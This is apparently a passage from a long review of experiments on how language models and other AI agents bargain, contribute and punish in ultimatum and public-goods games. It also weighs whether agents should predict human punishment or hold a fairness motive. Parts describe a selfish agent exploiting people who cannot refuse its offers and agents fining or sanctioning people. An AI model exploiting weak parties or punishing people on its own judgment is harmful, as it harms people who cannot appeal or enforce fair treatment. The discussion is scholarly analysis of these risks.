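O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) questions whether accurate prediction explains anything about the mind. That objection is serious for psychologists but less so for an agent's designer, who can use predictions without an explanation as long as they hold in new situations.

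### Refusals and punishment in the training data

The table compares what these two predictors learned from.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Binz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,673 adults, all in the United States | More than 60,000, mostly from WEIRD societies |
| Typical task | Choosing a row in a table of payoffs | Learning, memory, and choices between gambles |
| Ultimatum offers to refuse | None | None among the listed tasks |
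| A stage for punishing other players | None | None among the listed tasks |
| Reported test on antisocial punishment | None | None |

A two-by-two table can represent a very simple ultimatum game, in which the responder decides in advance whether to refuse a low offer, only if refusal leaves both players with the same minimal payoff. Randomly drawn payoffs seldom meet that condition. Zhu and colleagues' data may contain some generosity and spite, but no reactions to unfair treatment, because the players never saw what their partners had chosen.

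Binz and colleagues plan to add economic games and social psychology to Psych-101. They tested Centaur on economic games from outside the training data, and it predicted people's choices well, but the study they cite for this test is about repeated games between two players. Llama's original training text probably included descriptions of ultimatum experiments, so Centaur may predict some refusals of low offers, but its accuracy on memory tasks and gambles doesn't show how well it would do so.

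More data from Americans would not fix a model's predictions about punishment in other countries. A predictor trained only on data from Boston would predict that adding a punishment stage raises contributions in Muscat too, but Herrmann and colleagues found that it did not. Psych-101 also has little information about participants' backgrounds, which makes it harder for a model to learn that people in different places play the same game differently.

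### How a best response finds the predictor's mistakes

An agent uses a predictor by choosing its best response, the action with the highest predicted average payoff. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, Kolumbus and Noti (2019) found that neural networks did better than established behavioural models. They scored their predictors partly by economic value, which measures how useful predictions are for making decisions. However, a predictor that is accurate on average can still lead an agent to a terrible choice.

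Suppose an agent is dividing 10 with people who have the acceptance rates used earlier. Its predictor is exactly right about every offer except an offer of 1, which people rarely make. Both the acceptance rates and the shares of past offers are made up.

| Offer | Share of past offers | Real chance of acceptance | Predicted chance | Predicted earnings | Real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 10 percent | 70 percent | 6.3 | 0.9 |
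| 2 | 3 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 10 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 35 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 50 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 5.0 | 5.0 |

On offers that people actually made, the predictor is off by only 1.2 percentage points on average. But the agent offers 1 every time, because that offer has the highest predicted earnings, 6.3. It actually earns 0.9, much less than it would have earned by offering half. The agent would have made the same choice at any predicted acceptance rate above 63 percent for an offer of 1.

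An agent that picks the deal with the highest forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too high. This happens even when the predictor is as likely to underrate a deal as to overrate it. Suppose 20 possible deals are all worth 5, and the predictor rates each one 4 or 6 with equal probability. At least one deal will almost certainly be rated 6, so the agent will choose a deal rated 6 and get 5. Negotiations over several issues have many more possible deals than that, so a large error is more likely.

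Underestimates of how often people accept an offer last longer than overestimates. An agent that keeps offering 1 soon learns that people refuse. If the predictor had instead put the acceptance rate for an offer of 4 at 70 percent, the agent would have offered 5 and earned 5 instead of 5.7. It would never have offered 4, so it would not have discovered the error.

A designer can reduce the danger by having the agent use a cautious estimate where data are scarce, or by keeping it close to offers that people make, as piKL does in *Diplomacy*. The most direct remedy is to let the agent play with people and retrain the predictor on how they respond to its choices.

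### A redistribution rule designed for simulated people

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained predictors of human play on data from a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same number or fewer. In each round, the players decided how many of their coins to put into a fund, which grew by 60 percent. A rule then divided the fund among them.

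Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while three others have 4 coins each and put in all of them. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The researchers compared three standard ways of dividing it.

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each of the others gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

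The third rule rewards players for how much they contribute relative to their means, but the rich player contributes 5 and gets back less than 4. When people played under this rule, rich players' contributions did not rise as the other players' did.

To find a better rule, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how the players contributed and voted. A learning program then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. The researchers tested that rule on real people, added the new data to the simulation, and repeated the process.

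In the final tests, new groups played under two rules and voted on which to use in a further paid round. The trained rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against the second rule and 54.5 percent against the third. When the other players had only 2 coins each, there was no reliable difference between the trained rule and the third. The trained rule also paid according to the fraction contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

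Koster and colleagues also trained a rule in the same way on simulated players who maximized their own earnings. Real people preferred the rule trained on imitations of people, by 57.2 percent. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule trained on earnings maximizers paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. In games with real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

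This is good evidence that a designer can do better with a model of real people than with a model of income maximizers. It's weaker evidence about fairness, because a rich player who gets little back has a selfish reason to stop contributing as well as a fairness-based one. The players also had no way to pay to punish one another, so a designer couldn't use a simulation built from their choices to predict that people in some places would punish the most generous contributors. Researchers would first need to have people in those places play a version with punishment.

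## Language models in ultimatum and punishment games

Unlike agents trained only with reward maximizers, large language models learn from text that describes people refusing unfair offers. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of writing, including arguments about fairness, game theory textbooks and published ultimatum experiments. They then train it further with rewards. Most chatbots get more reward for answers that people rate highly. Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, also get rewards for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

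Training a language model to earn high ratings and training it to find correct answers could push its offers in a bargaining game in opposite directions. Neither kind of training rewards the model with the money in the game. A model that earns high ratings for balanced advice may recommend an even split, while one trained to find correct answers may treat the game as an exercise whose only solution is the smallest possible offer.

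The money in these experiments is also imaginary. A model that refuses $2 loses nothing outside the text, whereas a person gives up $2 they could have kept. The model's choices are most comparable to people's answers about hypothetical money, which can differ a good deal from what people do when they are paid.

### Offers from 7 to 68 percent

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or an AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times with no memory of earlier runs, and also asked for the lowest share the model would accept as responder.

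| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 percent | 11.8 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1 percent | 16.5 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 percent | 10.0 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 percent | 46.7 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 percent | 36.3 percent |

GPT-5 mini came close to backward induction in both roles. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer looks the most human, but it is misleading because it combines very different offers. The model offered nearly the whole sum when it played for itself with another AI, and about 72 percentage points less when it advised a person.

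Four of the six models offered people 7 to 27 points more than they offered AIs, as a selfish proposer would if it expected people to reject offers more often. Gemma offered people 24 points less than AIs. When the stakes were higher, four models offered a smaller share, Gemma offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini offered the same share.

Models often justified offers above half as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and give an AI $9, although Mistral usually demanded only about half. Araujo and Uhlig first described such offers as altruistic, but concluded in a revised version of their paper that the offers reflect the risk of refusal. That explanation seems more plausible, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

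The researchers also estimated how much money the proposers lost:

forgone share = (highest feasible payoff − actual payoff) / highest feasible payoff

The analysis assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25 percent and refuses anything lower, and that an AI responder accepts any offer that meets the model's own average minimum. GPT-5 mini lost 8 percent of the feasible payoff when it played for itself with another AI, but 60 percent when it played with a person, because many of its offers were below 25 percent. DeepSeek did worst when advising a person who faced an AI. It recommended offering about 10 percent, which was less than it would accept as the AI responder, and so lost the entire feasible payoff.

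The 25 percent cutoff makes generous offers look more wasteful than they are. A proposer who offers 40 percent counts as losing a fifth of the feasible payoff. But real people refuse some offers above 25 percent, and given the refusal rates that Güth and Kocher summarize, a proposer earns the most by offering between 40 and 50 percent.

Five of these six models were small enough to run on a laptop. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered 30 to 47 percent, within the usual human range. They offered more to people than to AIs, and demanded 11 to 26 points more when acting for a person. They still lost 25 to 63 percent of the feasible payoff.

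Gu's explanation for the narrower range is that training on human feedback leads models to behave as if they were human. The experiment can't test this, because the chatbots differ from the earlier models in many other ways. A simpler possibility is that the chatbots learned from text that people dislike low offers, which would be enough to make them offer people more and demand more on people's behalf.

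### Offers when the partner cannot refuse

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared the ultimatum offers and dictator gifts of ten models, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. They adapted the instructions that Andersen and colleagues had used in Indian villages and told the models to respond as if they were human. The table averages their results over the five sums.

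| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 percent | 34 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 percent | 22 percent |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| Opus 4.1 | 19 percent | 3 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 percent | 0 percent |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37 percent | 41 percent |
| GPT-4o | 35 percent | 46 percent |
| GPT-4 | 22 percent | 49 percent |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5 percent | 35 percent |
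| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 percent | 7 percent |

The paper's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its list of model versions has GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so the exact versions of these two models are uncertain.

Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the partner could refuse, than in the dictator game, where the partner could not. DeepSeek-R1 and Opus gave almost nothing as dictators, so generosity explains little of what they offered in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 gave about a third even as dictator.

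Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models failed to understand the strategic difference between the games. A model that offered less in the ultimatum game may instead have been following an argument in its instructions. Both versions urged the proposer to offer as little as possible, but the ultimatum version also argued at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. People who read the same ultimatum instructions in the original experiment offered only 19 percent on average, about half the usual offer.

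Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers ended the prompt by repeating the instruction to respond as a human, Kimi's ultimatum offers rose by about 30 percentage points and Opus's by about 21, while Sonnet's fell by about 7. A designer therefore can't assume that a figure such as Kimi's 5 percent will hold with a different prompt.

### Rewarding instead of punishing

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Players in the first group could spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token,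 and each token spent on punishment took away three.

| Players | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 | Near zero by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 0 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0 percent |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0 percent |
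| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30 percent |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0 percent |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 | 7 percent |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51 percent |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69 percent |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike people. Llama contributed as much as people did but rarely punished anyone. That may work among copies of Llama, but a group that only rewards contributors lets a determined free-rider keep everything it gains.

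Rewards also leave the group with more tokens than punishment does. A reward moves a token from one player to another, while each token spent on punishment removes four tokens from the group in total. o3-mini with high reasoning effort punished most relative to its rewards and earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

The reasoning models, in the bottom five rows, contributed less than the others. o1-mini's written explanation was that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. But the models also differ in size and other training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. o3-mini's average contributions rose with reasoning effort. The researchers ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each, so those two results are especially uncertain. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

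### Punishing the players who contribute most

The ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show who was punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, by Teo (2026), used the design of Herrmann and colleagues' 16-city experiment. The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, which Teo tested in six sizes from half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Model size | Change in last-round contribution when punishment was available | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
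|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | −0.51 | −0.25 |

In the human data Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the language models, it lowered them slightly at every model size. At three sizes, players who contributed more were punished more, while the largest of the six models punished low contributors more.

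Punishing high contributors resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities. Revenge seemed to explain part of the punishment in those cities, but it does not explain the models' choices. At every size, the punishment a model received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next. Two of the three sizes that punished high contributors already did so in the first round, before anyone had received punishment. The third, the 7-billion-parameter model, punished low contributors more in its first round.

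Teo also changed the name of the punishment while keeping its cost and effect the same. The figures above come from prompts that called it a "deduction". When the prompt called it a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens in the last round, slightly more than the 15.6 without punishment. Calling it "points" instead of a "deduction" cut the 14-billion-parameter model's contribution from 10.3 to 5.9. No word consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes.

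The findings about whom the models punished are tentative because the relation between contributions and punishment changed substantially with the wording, and the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment. There is better evidence that, unlike people in many societies, the models did not contribute more when threatened with punishment. However, they are old, fairly small models from one family, and larger models may behave differently.

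### Do models just repeat famous experiments?

A model may make a humanlike offer because its training text included reports of what people offer. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contains direct evidence of this. In examples that Polachek and colleagues published, the reasoning included the findings that people often refuse offers below 20 percent and that proposers typically offer 30 to 40 percent, and it ended with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20. Yet the model's most common offer across the whole experiment was 1 rupee, so having information about human results did not determine what it offered.

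A stronger test changes the rules so that the remembered answer earns less. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with twelve open models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who refuses gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, so refusing earns more than accepting an offer of 30 but less than accepting an offer of 45. A model that repeated the usual human pattern would accept 30. Bin Tareaf gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, so that the results did not depend on what other copies of the model proposed.

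The only reasoning model in the group was also the only model to set its threshold at 40, as the new payoffs required. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold. Another had no threshold until the rules changed, and then set one at the usual human level instead of 40.

That last model is the clearest case of recall. Recall is a harder explanation to apply to the three models without a threshold, because a model relying on memorized human results would at least refuse the lowest offers. These three seem to have followed neither the payoffs nor human behavior. The reasoning model's success shows that it could follow unfamiliar rules. It doesn't show that the model was only maximizing points, because a responder who disliked unfair offers would also refuse anything below 40. The sample also included only one reasoning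 model, so the test can't establish that reasoning training caused the success.

Another problem for claims about what models prefer is that irrelevant details can change their choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of 71 purely cosmetic changes made a detectable difference, though, compared with 56 of 111 changes to what the models were told or how the game was set up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also compares neutral, moral and risk-related descriptions of the same prisoner's dilemma and finds that the description can change how much models cooperate.

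Research on one model suggests that its choices in different games depend on some of the same internal activity, rather than on separate memories of each game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to play the dictator game either generously or selfishly, and identified patterns of internal activity that differed between the two. They then removed the instruction and pushed the activity in the generous direction. This raised the model's dictator gifts, and also its ultimatum offers, its contributions to a public good and the smallest offer it would accept as responder.

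The adjustment raised the smallest offer the model would accept. Greater generosity alone would have lowered it, so the adjustment seems to have moved the model towards equal division in general. It barely changed answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model produce larger numbers. However, the researchers found the patterns by telling the model which kind of person to play. The patterns may represent how a fair person behaves, which the model could use to play a role without having a stable motive of its own.

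### Does reward training lead to payoff maximization?

The evidence on reasoning training is mixed. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 percent, DeepSeek-R1 usually offered one rupee, and o1-mini mostly contributed little or nothing. But the model that Polachek and colleagues call GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, even though its instructions included an argument for the lowest possible offer.

The prompts may explain much of this difference, because they imply different goals. Araujo and Uhlig gave GPT-5 mini a short description of the game and asked what it would propose, which encourages a textbook solution. Polachek and colleagues told their models to respond as humans. A model that reasons well can pursue either goal, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily make it more selfish.

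*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. It compared models with and without written reasoning, and found that reasoning first made their choices more consistent and closer to maximizing their expected winnings. Most of those choices were gambles that affected nobody else. In a small ultimatum test, the researchers also induced sadness or disgust in a reasoning model, Qwen3, either through the prompt or by changing its internal activity. The model then refused more unfair offers, as people in those moods do. When the emotion came from the prompt, the model's written reasoning tended to use it as a premise, as in "because I feel X, I choose Y".

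Training a model to follow instructions seems to encourage cooperation. Teo compared Qwen models before and after this training and found that the trained versions contributed more in the first round. Larger models settled at lower contributions in later rounds. Comparing models before and after training is more direct than comparing different companies' products, but the prompts differed. Before the training, the models had to complete a sentence about how much a player contributed, while afterward they answered a request. A cleaner experiment would test versions of one model, saved after each stage of training, on the same games.

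None of these studies covers a model released in late 2026. GPT-5.4, one of the more recent models, nearly always offered 40 out of 100 points in Fu and colleagues' experiment. That is almost exactly the average human offer, but under the experiment's rules it was also the lowest offer that a responder who cared only about money was certain to accept. A proposer might therefore choose it either to copy people or to maximize its own payoff.

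## Predicting human punishment versus caring about fairness

Two kinds of agent could make offers like GPT-5.4's. An agent that predicts punishment makes fair offers because it expects people to refuse worse ones. An agent with a fairness motive gives weight to what people receive, even when they can't refuse or punish a bad offer.

### Two agents that both offer 4

Suppose two agents each divide 10 with people who refuse offers at the rates used earlier, and the smallest offer allowed is 1. The selfish agent counts only its own money. The fair agent also loses something for being ahead:

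fair agent's utility = own money − (lead)² / 8

The lead is how much more the agent has than its partner. If the agent keeps 6 and gives 4, its lead is 2 and its utility is 5.5. If it keeps 9 and gives 1, its lead is 8 and its utility is 1.

People accept an offer of 4 in 95 percent of cases and always accept 5. The selfish agent therefore expects 5.7 from offering 4 and 5 from offering half. The fair agent expects about 5.2 from offering 4 and 5 from offering half. Both offer 4, so a person dealing with them sees no difference.

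The penalty is squared because the Fehr-Schmidt formula would not work in this example. With a beta of 0.3, an agent using that formula would also offer 4, but it would give as little as possible to a partner who could not refuse. A dictator game can therefore fail to reveal a weak dislike of inequality.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how intrinsic a motive is by how little compliance depends on outside rewards. This could be tested in these two agents by changing what they gain from being fair and checking whether their offers change.

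### Three tests

The simplest test is to remove the partner's right to refuse. The selfish agent then offers 1, and the fair agent still offers 4.

Researchers can also weaken the partner's power to punish without removing it. In a game Suleiman devised in 1996, both players receive a fraction of the proposed amounts after a refusal. The game is the ultimatum game if the fraction is zero and the dictator game if it is one. Güth and Kovács (2000) ran four versions with 80 people at a Hungarian university in *Why do people veto?*. The table compares the participants' first-round offers with what the two agents would do.

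| What both players keep after a refusal | Selfish agent's offer, out of 10 | Fair agent's offer, out of 10 | People's average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 36 percent |
| A third of the proposed amounts | 4 | 4 | 28 percent |
| Two thirds of the proposed amounts | 2 | 4 | 25 percent |
| All of the proposed amounts | 1 | 4 | 12 percent |

The agents make offers as if people refuse the same offers in every version where refusing has an effect. This is close to what Güth and Kovács found. The lowest offer that responders would accept averaged 42 percent in the ultimatum game and 44 percent in the two versions with weaker punishment.

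The selfish agent still offers 4 when a third of the money remains after a refusal, so a test that weakens the partner only slightly would not reveal the difference. People's offers fell by two thirds between the first version and the last, which suggests that the average proposer acted largely out of fear of refusal. But the responders also had their own money, half as much as the sum being divided, and proposers may have thought the responders needed less. Suleiman's dictators gave 28 percent, more than his proposers gave when their partners had very little power to punish, so a small threat may make people somewhat less generous. An agent trained to copy people might show the same dip, which is a reason to test several levels of punishing power.

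The remaining test is to hide the true split from the responder. Suppose the sum is 20, but the responder believes it is 10. The selfish agent offers 4 and keeps 16, because the responder accepts that offer as often as before. The fair agent offers 9, because its penalty depends on how much more it actually gets than the responder.

The experiments with hidden payoffs showed that people often fail tests like this one, so an agent that fails is not necessarily less fair than a person. For an agent that punishes, researchers can instead hide the punishment from others. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people run by a language model punished selfish behaviour 64.8 percent of the time when others could see it and 48.9 percent when nobody could. About a quarter of the punishment depended on an audience. The rest might reflect a motive to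 punish, or the model might have written what people usually do in that situation.

A selfish agent could still pass all three tests if it expected its offers to become public later, or if its training had rewarded generosity in tests like these. Passing is better evidence that an agent cares about fairness when it has no such reason to be generous.

### The case for prediction alone

An agent that only predicts punishment can adapt to local norms. It can offer half where people refuse anything less, and avoid very high offers where people refuse those too. The fair agent in the example would also offer half where people refuse less. But where people accept every offer, it would still give 4, regardless of what they consider fair, because its designer wrote a single standard of fairness into its reward.

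However, a selfish agent adapts to what people refuse, which can differ from what they consider fair. For example, it would offer Tsimane responders the minimum, although their neighbours offered them far more. It could also learn to predict those offers, but it would have no selfish reason to match them.

An agent that only predicts punishment, and gives no weight to other people's payoffs, also has no reason to reduce those payoffs out of envy or revenge. By contrast, some inequity-averse agents in Harvest fined one another until the group's score was far below zero. But a selfish agent will still hurt people when doing so increases its reward. For example, it will look for offenders if it earns a reward for each one it punishes.

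### What people cannot enforce

The main objection to relying on prediction is that people get only what they can enforce. In the example, a person dealing with the selfish agent receives 3.8 on average in the ordinary ultimatum game. She receives 1.6 when two thirds of the money remains after a refusal, and 1 when she cannot refuse. With the fair agent, she receives between 3.8 and 4 in every version.

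The people least able to refuse an offer may also be those who most need the money. In Andersen and colleagues' experiment, for example, Indian villagers hardly ever rejected offers when the stakes were highest. A selfish agent that predicted rejections perfectly would learn that it could offer poor people a smaller share of the sums that mattered most to them.

Defenders of prediction can reply that the remedy is to give people more power. A law could require agents to disclose the full split, or fine their owners for exploiting people who cannot refuse. An agent that predicts the fine will behave well whatever its motives, which are harder for a regulator to check than its payments.

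This is a good reply when somebody has noticed the problem, but Güth and Kovács found that people misjudge how much protection they need. In the first round, responders expected an average of 34 percent from a proposer they could not refuse, but proposers gave 12 percent. Responders could bid for the right to refuse, and they bid 381 forints for full power to refuse and 613 for the weakest version. Güth and Kovács suggest that responders may have disliked the waste that a full refusal would cause.

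### The case against shared motives

Anyone who gives an agent a fairness motive must decide whose fairness it should copy. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira et al., 2023) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain people's choices. It measured altruism in an online cooking game by the number of onions players shared per soup they delivered. The method inferred a higher weight on sharing for Latino participants than for White participants. An agent given either weight would apply one group's standard when dealing with the other.

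Norms also change over time. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training a robot on children's stories, which can teach it parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion.

An agent trained in Boston to predict punishment would misjudge people in Muscat, much as an agent that cares about fairness could apply the wrong standard there. But when people refuse the first agent's offers, it learns that its predictions were wrong. Refusals don't correct the second agent's motive in this way, because it can keep meeting its own standard of fairness even where that standard is wrong.

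In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that each community adapt its own copy of a shared model and keep teaching it as norms change. This would avoid a single worldwide standard, but each community would still have to decide who may teach its copy. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an extremist group could teach its copy to deny the Holocaust.

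People can also exploit an agent that cares about them. Suppose the fair agent divides 10 with someone who cannot refuse, and she falsely says she has just lost 4. To keep its lead at 2, the agent now gives her 6 instead of 4. The same lie would have no effect on the selfish agent. People can corrupt what an agent learns too, as when a group of users deliberately taught the chatbot Tay to use offensive language. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking which users are trustworthy and testing new norms before an agent acts on them.

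People can exploit selfish agents too. Those who know they are training an agent can refuse more offers and teach it to offer more than it needs to. A designer can also make a fair agent harder to exploit by having it check claims or be generous only to people who cooperate.

### Should agents punish people?

An agent motivated to enforce fairness, and not only to be fair itself, would sometimes pay to make a person worse off. The best argument for allowing this is that enforcement benefits everyone in a group while only the punisher bears the cost, which an agent could do on the group's behalf. Punishment raised contributions in Zurich. An agent that refuses low offers also gives people a reason to make fair ones, as in the simulations of mixed populations.

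Some language models would be poor predictors of human punishment, since several that Teo tested punished high contributors more than low ones. Even a model that recognized violations correctly would need to know how people in a given place respond to them. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls these informal rules about enforcement metanorms, and they vary substantially between societies.

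The sacrifice required to punish someone may not deter an agent as it deters a person. A person who pays a dollar to punish loses money she could have spent, whereas an agent loses part of a score, and its designer decides how much that loss matters.

Leibo and colleagues point out that machines already sanction people mildly, by refusing requests or challenging what users say. They can imagine an artificial teacher reprimanding a disruptive pupil. But they warn that a government could order every language model to reprimand impolite speech, which they find rather dystopian for a liberal democracy. They argue that machines should sanction people only under a well-designed system for deciding what to sanction.

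The argument for punishment is much stronger when an agent refuses a bad offer on behalf of someone it represents than when it fines a stranger. Refusing protects the person whose money is at stake, and that person can tell the agent which offers to refuse. The stranger may never have agreed to deal with the agent and may have no way to appeal the fine.

### Learning what a group punishes

An agent can learn a norm by watching what others punish, so designers don't have to write it in. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), groups of eight agents gathered berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, but it took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of each later berry from 4 points to 1. Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid that colour.

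In other runs, the game visibly marked any agent that ate a poisonous berry. A player who fired a beam at another player lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, a net gain of 15. Agents first learned to punish marked players, and then to avoid the poison. They avoided it more reliably when the game also marked anyone who ate a certain harmless berry, apparently because the extra rule gave them more practice. With the extra rule, the group's total score was higher only in the middle of training.

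Arbitrary rules of this kind are called silly rules. In simulations for *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden were less likely to collapse when their members wrongly lost confidence that others would punish violations.

The berry agents learned to predict punishment in a limited sense, since they came to avoid acts that brought it. They did not acquire a motive to be fair or to enforce rules. Punishing a marked player earned them 15 points, whereas people who punish free-riders in the laboratory lose money. The agents also didn't have to work out what counted as a violation, because the game marked it.

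In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent saw a public record of who had punished whom and in what circumstances. It used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicted whether the group would disapprove of an act. The agent then received extra reward for punishing when the classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty for punishing when it did not.

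In one of their games, berries of three colours grew faster the more of the field their colour filled. Half the agents earned double from red berries and half from green, so everyone gained from settling on one colour but they disagreed about which. Groups with the classifier settled on a colour more often and earned more. They did not punish less overall, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished. But some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred.

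This design gives the agent both the ability to predict punishment and a motive to punish, but the researchers supplied the motive, which is to side with the group whatever it punishes. Where people usually punished the highest contributors, the agent would earn a reward for joining in. Its own compliance is still selfish, because it follows the norm to avoid punishment and would have no reason to follow it if nobody could punish it.

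Changing norms could also be a problem for this agent. Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze the classifier partway through training. When they let it keep learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell, possibly because the agents forgot how to treat violations that had become rare.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) had newcomers start by assuming that most people in a population follow the same rules while pursuing their own goals. This lets a newcomer infer the rules from what people avoid doing as well as from violations. Inferring the rules helps the agent predict people's behavior, but why the agent should obey them is a separate question.

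### Language models as newcomers

Language models already know many human norms from their training text, so researchers use invented rules to test whether the models can learn new ones. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cafés and shops with 50 hidden rules, such as which door to use. Anyone who broke a rule got a red mark that everybody could see. After 200 steps of practice, the best model finished its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of test episodes.

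The models sometimes learned from being punished but learned little when other agents were punished. Such a model might have to offend people before it learned what offends them. The experiment tests whether a model can predict punishment and comply with norms, but it cannot show why the model complies, because violations also lowered its score.

A model can also follow a norm without knowing which behaviour the norm requires. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues had a model join a group that answered difficult questions together. The group shared its reasoning only with members who followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol. When the group also had unenforced habits, such as using the invented word "velmish", the models copied those too, even when the researchers penalized unnecessary copying.

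A model that learned the ultimatum game by imitating people might copy their refusals along with incidental habits such as greetings, without learning that people refuse because the offer is low. Such imitation involves neither predicting punishment nor wanting to be fair.

### When a prediction becomes a motive

Leibo and colleagues question how separate prediction and motive are in people. In their theory, a person decides what to do by asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person would do there. She predicts her own behavior this way and then acts on the prediction. Approval and disapproval from others shape these predictions until she no longer has to think about them. For example, a vegetarian is not tempted to buy meat when she learns that it is on sale.

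Such a person could give 4 out of 10 to someone who cannot refuse, because she expects a person like herself to do so. The theory therefore explains how a motive could develop from prediction, but it does not show that an artificial agent acquires a stable one. Leibo and colleagues note that a short instruction can make a language model act like a righteous person or a psychopath, so a model that passes all three tests in one role could fail them in another.

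*Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes a simpler link. People tend to find unexpected events unpleasant, and someone who feels bad is more likely to be unfriendly to whoever caused the feeling. Much enforcement could then begin as a reaction to surprise, without any concern for fairness. By the same reasoning, an unusually generous act might provoke hostility.

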